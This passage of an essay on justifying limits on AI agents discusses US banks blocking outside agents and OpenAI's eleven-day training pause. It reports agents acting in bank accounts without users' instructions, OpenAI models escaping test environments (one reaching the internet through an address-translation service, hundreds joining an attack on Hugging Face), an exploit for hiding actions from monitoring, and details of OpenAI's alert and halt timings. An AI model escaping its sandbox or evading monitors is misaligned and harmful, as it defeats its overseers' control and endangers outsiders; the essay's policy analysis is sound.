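The purchasing company needs no special right to stop its fiftieth agent, just as nobody needs one to keep their own lorry in the garage. If the orders endanger only the company's money, the company needs no further justification.

On a platform, consent and fair play can support each other. The terms show that the owner agreed to some limit, and an even spread of refusals shows that the others are accepting the limit too. Both grounds weaken as the platform becomes harder to avoid. An owner that reaches all its customers through one marketplace has about as much choice about accepting the terms as Hume's passenger has about staying on the ship.

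A shared limit is hardest to impose on agents of unconnected organisations. Reid and colleagues place these agents in the third tier, where trust between the parties is "verified or absent". Any governance comes from participants who voluntarily adopt shared standards and build public infrastructure, such as registries of agents' identities. Nobody sees every agent's actions, so nobody could keep the ledger that a shared budget requires. Reid and colleagues also note that an organisation enters this tier by choosing to deploy agents there. That choice makes the organisation answerable for its agents, but it isn't agreement to a limit, because no scheme exists for it to join.

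The tier also contains agents that no organisation governs. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can approve their own use of highly autonomous agents, without the risk and compliance checks that slow companies down. A pact among companies would leave these agents out, so its cap would restrict only the more careful operators. Legislation could cover more agents, but a government would first have to decide which harms to count and who should count them.

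In practice, restrictions in this tier come from whoever controls access to something the agents try to use. A bank or a website has a strong claim to decide who may use its own system. But if most large banks make the same decision in the same month, a whole class of agents loses access even though nobody had the authority to decide that for everyone.

### The banks that shut out outside agents

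In October 2026, several of the largest American banks restricted outside AI agents or blocked them completely. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley among them. The banks said they struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent's activity or the agent had gone rogue.

Little is known about the incidents. Axios reported on 22 October that some agents had tried to act in bank accounts, apparently independently of their users' instructions. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) adds that some customers had given agents their login details, and that banks usually flagged and blocked the resulting transactions. It doesn't give the number of incidents or the amount lost. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents without having seen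 a rogue one, according to a person familiar with the matter. Richard Wurster, the head of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said the firm had not had to block many.

Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, described the restrictions three days before the Axios story and gave another possible motive for them. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could automatically move idle cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

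No bank appears to have let vetted outside agents make payments. Citi let customers give certain data-sharing providers read-only access, but no outside agent could log in or carry out a transaction. JPMorgan's position, as Albu describes it, was that no outside agent could operate in its systems until its own protective tools were ready, although chief executive Jamie Dimon's statement that the bank would not admit "just any outside agent" might suggest an exception for approved ones. Schwab spoke of blocking "unauthorized" agents but did not explain how an agent becomes authorised. Some of the banks were reportedly helping to design an official route for Meta's agent, but the only source for this is a newsletter, *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026).

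Objections were hard to find. Dunya News and Albu quote bankers, an economist and a consultant, but no customer or developer of a blocked agent. Albu reports that American regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins, told Daly that restricting agents was right while they had no verifiable credentials. Customers' silence is weak evidence that they agreed. The banks stood to keep billions, but each customer stood to lose perhaps a few hundred dollars of interest a year, which is rarely worth a public fight.

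These blocks were bans, not spent budgets, so the owner of a careful agent could object that its agent was unlike the rogue ones. A bank's best reply is that the block is necessary because it can't yet tell the two apart, and a customer who loses savings may not recover them. A payment made with a password the customer shared may not count as unauthorised, so the customer could bear the loss. This reply justifies stopping unsupervised payments, but not refusing payments that the customer approves one by one. Bank of America itself regards such approval as the right way for money to leave an account.

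Private approval from regulators does little to justify a shared limit, because officials can't be asked to defend a decision they don't publish. Customers' consent is a slightly better justification, since they accept terms that restrict who may use their accounts, but they can't easily avoid a rule that five of the largest banks adopted together.

A bank may block all AI agents today because it fears rogue agents or because it fears losing deposits. These motives will lead to different decisions once an agent can carry a signed credential showing who authorised it and for what, the system Shikiar hopes to build. A bank concerned only with safety would then let the agent move its customer's cash to a competitor.

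In November the banks also tightened the rules for their own agents. BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several separated these agents from critical systems, limited how long they could keep working and blocked their access to passwords. The banks imposed these restrictions because of what other agents, OpenAI's models, had done elsewhere. They kept using their own agents under the new limits but shut outside agents out. Some difference in treatment is justified because a bank can inspect its own agents, but that justification weakens as outside agents become easier to verify.

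### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model being tested on an information-search task reached the internet, which it was not supposed to be able to do. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, explains that the model sent queries to a public chatbot through a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI responded by stopping all its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use resumed along with training, so staff had lost the use of the models as well.

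OpenAI was already under pressure because thousands of its agents had escaped their test environment in July, and hundreds of them had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and announced new controls in August, but the September incident showed that those controls were insufficient.

Only one model had misbehaved this time, but the cause was a configuration error in OpenAI's network restrictions, and any model behind them might have found the same way out. The pause therefore covered the systems that could share a flaw, much as an airline may ground every aircraft with a suspect part after one failure. A possible shared flaw is a better reason for a broad restriction than a general suspicion of AI agents, because it also shows when the restriction should end. OpenAI promised to resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed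 and had carried out further attacks on its own system. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of agents then tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws, that OpenAI fixed these, and that training resumed on 1 October.

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had grounds to complain about the pause, because the company owned the models, caused the error and bore most of the losses. But if a cloud provider found a similar error in its own network and stopped every customer's agents for eleven days, necessity might justify the stop, yet the customers would bear losses caused by the provider's mistake. They would have a stronger claim to compensation than D's owner has on an ordinary busy day.

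Outsiders had more reason to object that OpenAI had restricted its agents too little than too much. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also reports that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, and was seeking a court order requiring safeguards. An owner's right to run its own fleet as it likes does not extend to putting outsiders at risk.

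OpenAI's later controls should make such broad pauses rarer, because a company that can stop one job quickly has less need to stop them all. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November and EconoTimes summarised, describes a system that automatically pauses the work when a research model reaches the internet. The system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. As a fallback, every frontier research model halts if the system itself becomes unavailable.

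Almost all of this rests on OpenAI's own account. Staff disagreements over whether to disclose an incident go to a group inside the company. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An operator's assurance may be enough when it restricts only its own models, but if it restricted other owners' agents, those owners would want an outside check on whether the danger was real and whether it had passed.

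### Does a fair procedure make a refusal easier to accept?

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept decisions that go against them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who felt that officials had treated them fairly regarded those officials as more legitimate, even when they disliked the outcome. They judged fairness by whether they could tell their side of the story, whether the official seemed neutral and well-meaning, and whether the official treated them with respect.

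Surveys can't easily show that fair treatment causes acceptance, since people who already trust the police may also remember them as fairer. Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, officers at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script based on Tyler's ideas, and drivers rated these encounters more favourably than the usual ones. When researchers repeated the trial in Scotland, drivers who met the scripted officers were less satisfied than other drivers.

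The closest test with an automated decision is *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), a laboratory study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not alone make people think the result was fairer. Showing them how the algorithm arrived at the shares raised some people's ratings and lowered others', because it could also reveal that someone else did better. Letting the group adjust the division improved ratings throughout. Owners of agents might likewise care more about being able to trade headroom under the limit with each other afterwards than about getting a detailed explanation.

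In a much larger study of what people did, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues (2019) examined 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit and found that users who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from automated programs, which is encouraging for a system that has to explain thousands of refusals a day. But these users had usually broken a rule and could learn from the explanation, whereas a blocked agent has no such fault to correct, although its owner could learn to make requests at a less busy time.

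None of this research shows that an operator has the right to refuse anyone, since people may resent a just division or accept an unjust one because someone explained it politely. Tyler's findings also come from people who met officials face to face, whereas the owner of a blocked agent is often a company that finds the refusal in a log.

### Safeguards at machine speed

Reid and colleagues warn that agents can spread a failure through a system faster than people can intervene, and that oversight designed for a human pace becomes overloaded. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they had to pause the run. An agent that acts once a second could take 3,600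 actions in that hour, and 35 more in the 35 seconds after an order to halt. Because agents act so quickly, a blocked agent's opportunity may also be gone before anyone reads its complaint. A safeguard for its owner therefore has to work before the request, automatically at the moment of refusal, or after the event.

**Published rules** are available before any agent acts, so speed is no obstacle. Consent means little if the owner can't find out how the operator divides headroom, how much of the budget each type of action uses and who may change the rules. The operator can publish all this in a form that software can read. It may keep some details of its fraud detection secret, since attackers would study them, but that doesn't justify hiding the rule for dividing the budget.

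**Notice of the remaining headroom** lets an agent postpone a task or choose a smaller one, but it may also start the kind of race described earlier. Suppose four agents would each lose half their task's value by acting early. If the ledger shows room for three tasks, each agent can wait provided the others do too, but if it shows room for only one, they all have a reason to rush. If the operator hid the balance, agents could still probe the ledger by reserving headroom and cancelling. The operator could publish the balance in broad bands or after a delay, but it would do better to protect a share for each owner first and then publish everything.

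When the system refuses D, it could tell D's owner that the common account is full, that D's own account is not, and when the budget renews. It already has these facts, so sending them adds almost no delay. They also clear D of any suspicion that it broke a rule. The message shouldn't identify the companies that used the headroom, since that could reveal their plans.

The law requires reasons for a restriction only in some cases. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, makes online hosts explain why they remove content or suspend an account. But this applies only when the user's content is illegal or breaks the host's terms, so it probably doesn't cover an agent refused because others had spent the budget. An EU regulation on platforms that connect businesses with consumers fits better. Since July 2020, it has required platforms to give business users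 the specific facts behind a restriction by the time it takes effect. The European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025. EU data protection law gives individuals, but not companies, rights to information about fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. EU member states also had until 2 December 2026 to require written reasons when a platform restricts a worker's account. US law doesn't generally require private platforms to give reasons, although lenders must give them when they refuse credit.

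An appeal to a person usually comes too late to save the action. If a system refuses 1,000 requests a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes 167 hours, a full working day for 21 people. An automatic second check could catch a wrongly classified action within moments. A small reserve of extra approvals, like the fifty in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, could cover the few cases that a person must decide at once. Other appeals can wait, and reviewers can decide identical ones together. These appeals mainly help correct the charges for next time and establish whether the operator owes anything. Someone other than the operator should hear appeals, because many will concern the operator's own estimates.

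**Compensation** doesn't depend on speed, but it can attract false claims. If the operator paid $2 for every refused unit, D could request 1,000 units instead of 100 and collect $2,000 when they were refused. Equal tradable allowances avoid this because an owner is paid for what it gives up, not for what it requests. Without them, the operator could limit compensation to its own errors and to guaranteed headroom that it failed to deliver. Paying for its errors would also give the operator a reason to set accurate charges. The Nordic clearing house lacked that reason when its members bore most of the cost of a failed auction.

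**An end date** is automatic with a daily budget, but a ban has to be given one. Bank of America's restriction lasts until the bank has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and JPMorgan's lasts until its tools are ready. Each bank decides when its own condition is met, and neither loses much by waiting. Even a day is a long time for software, since an agent that places one order a minute would miss 1,440 orders. But people still need days to check a repair, as they did at OpenAI. A ban could therefore lapse on a fixed date unless the operator publishes evidence for extending it, and agents that can prove they don't share the flaw could return earlier.
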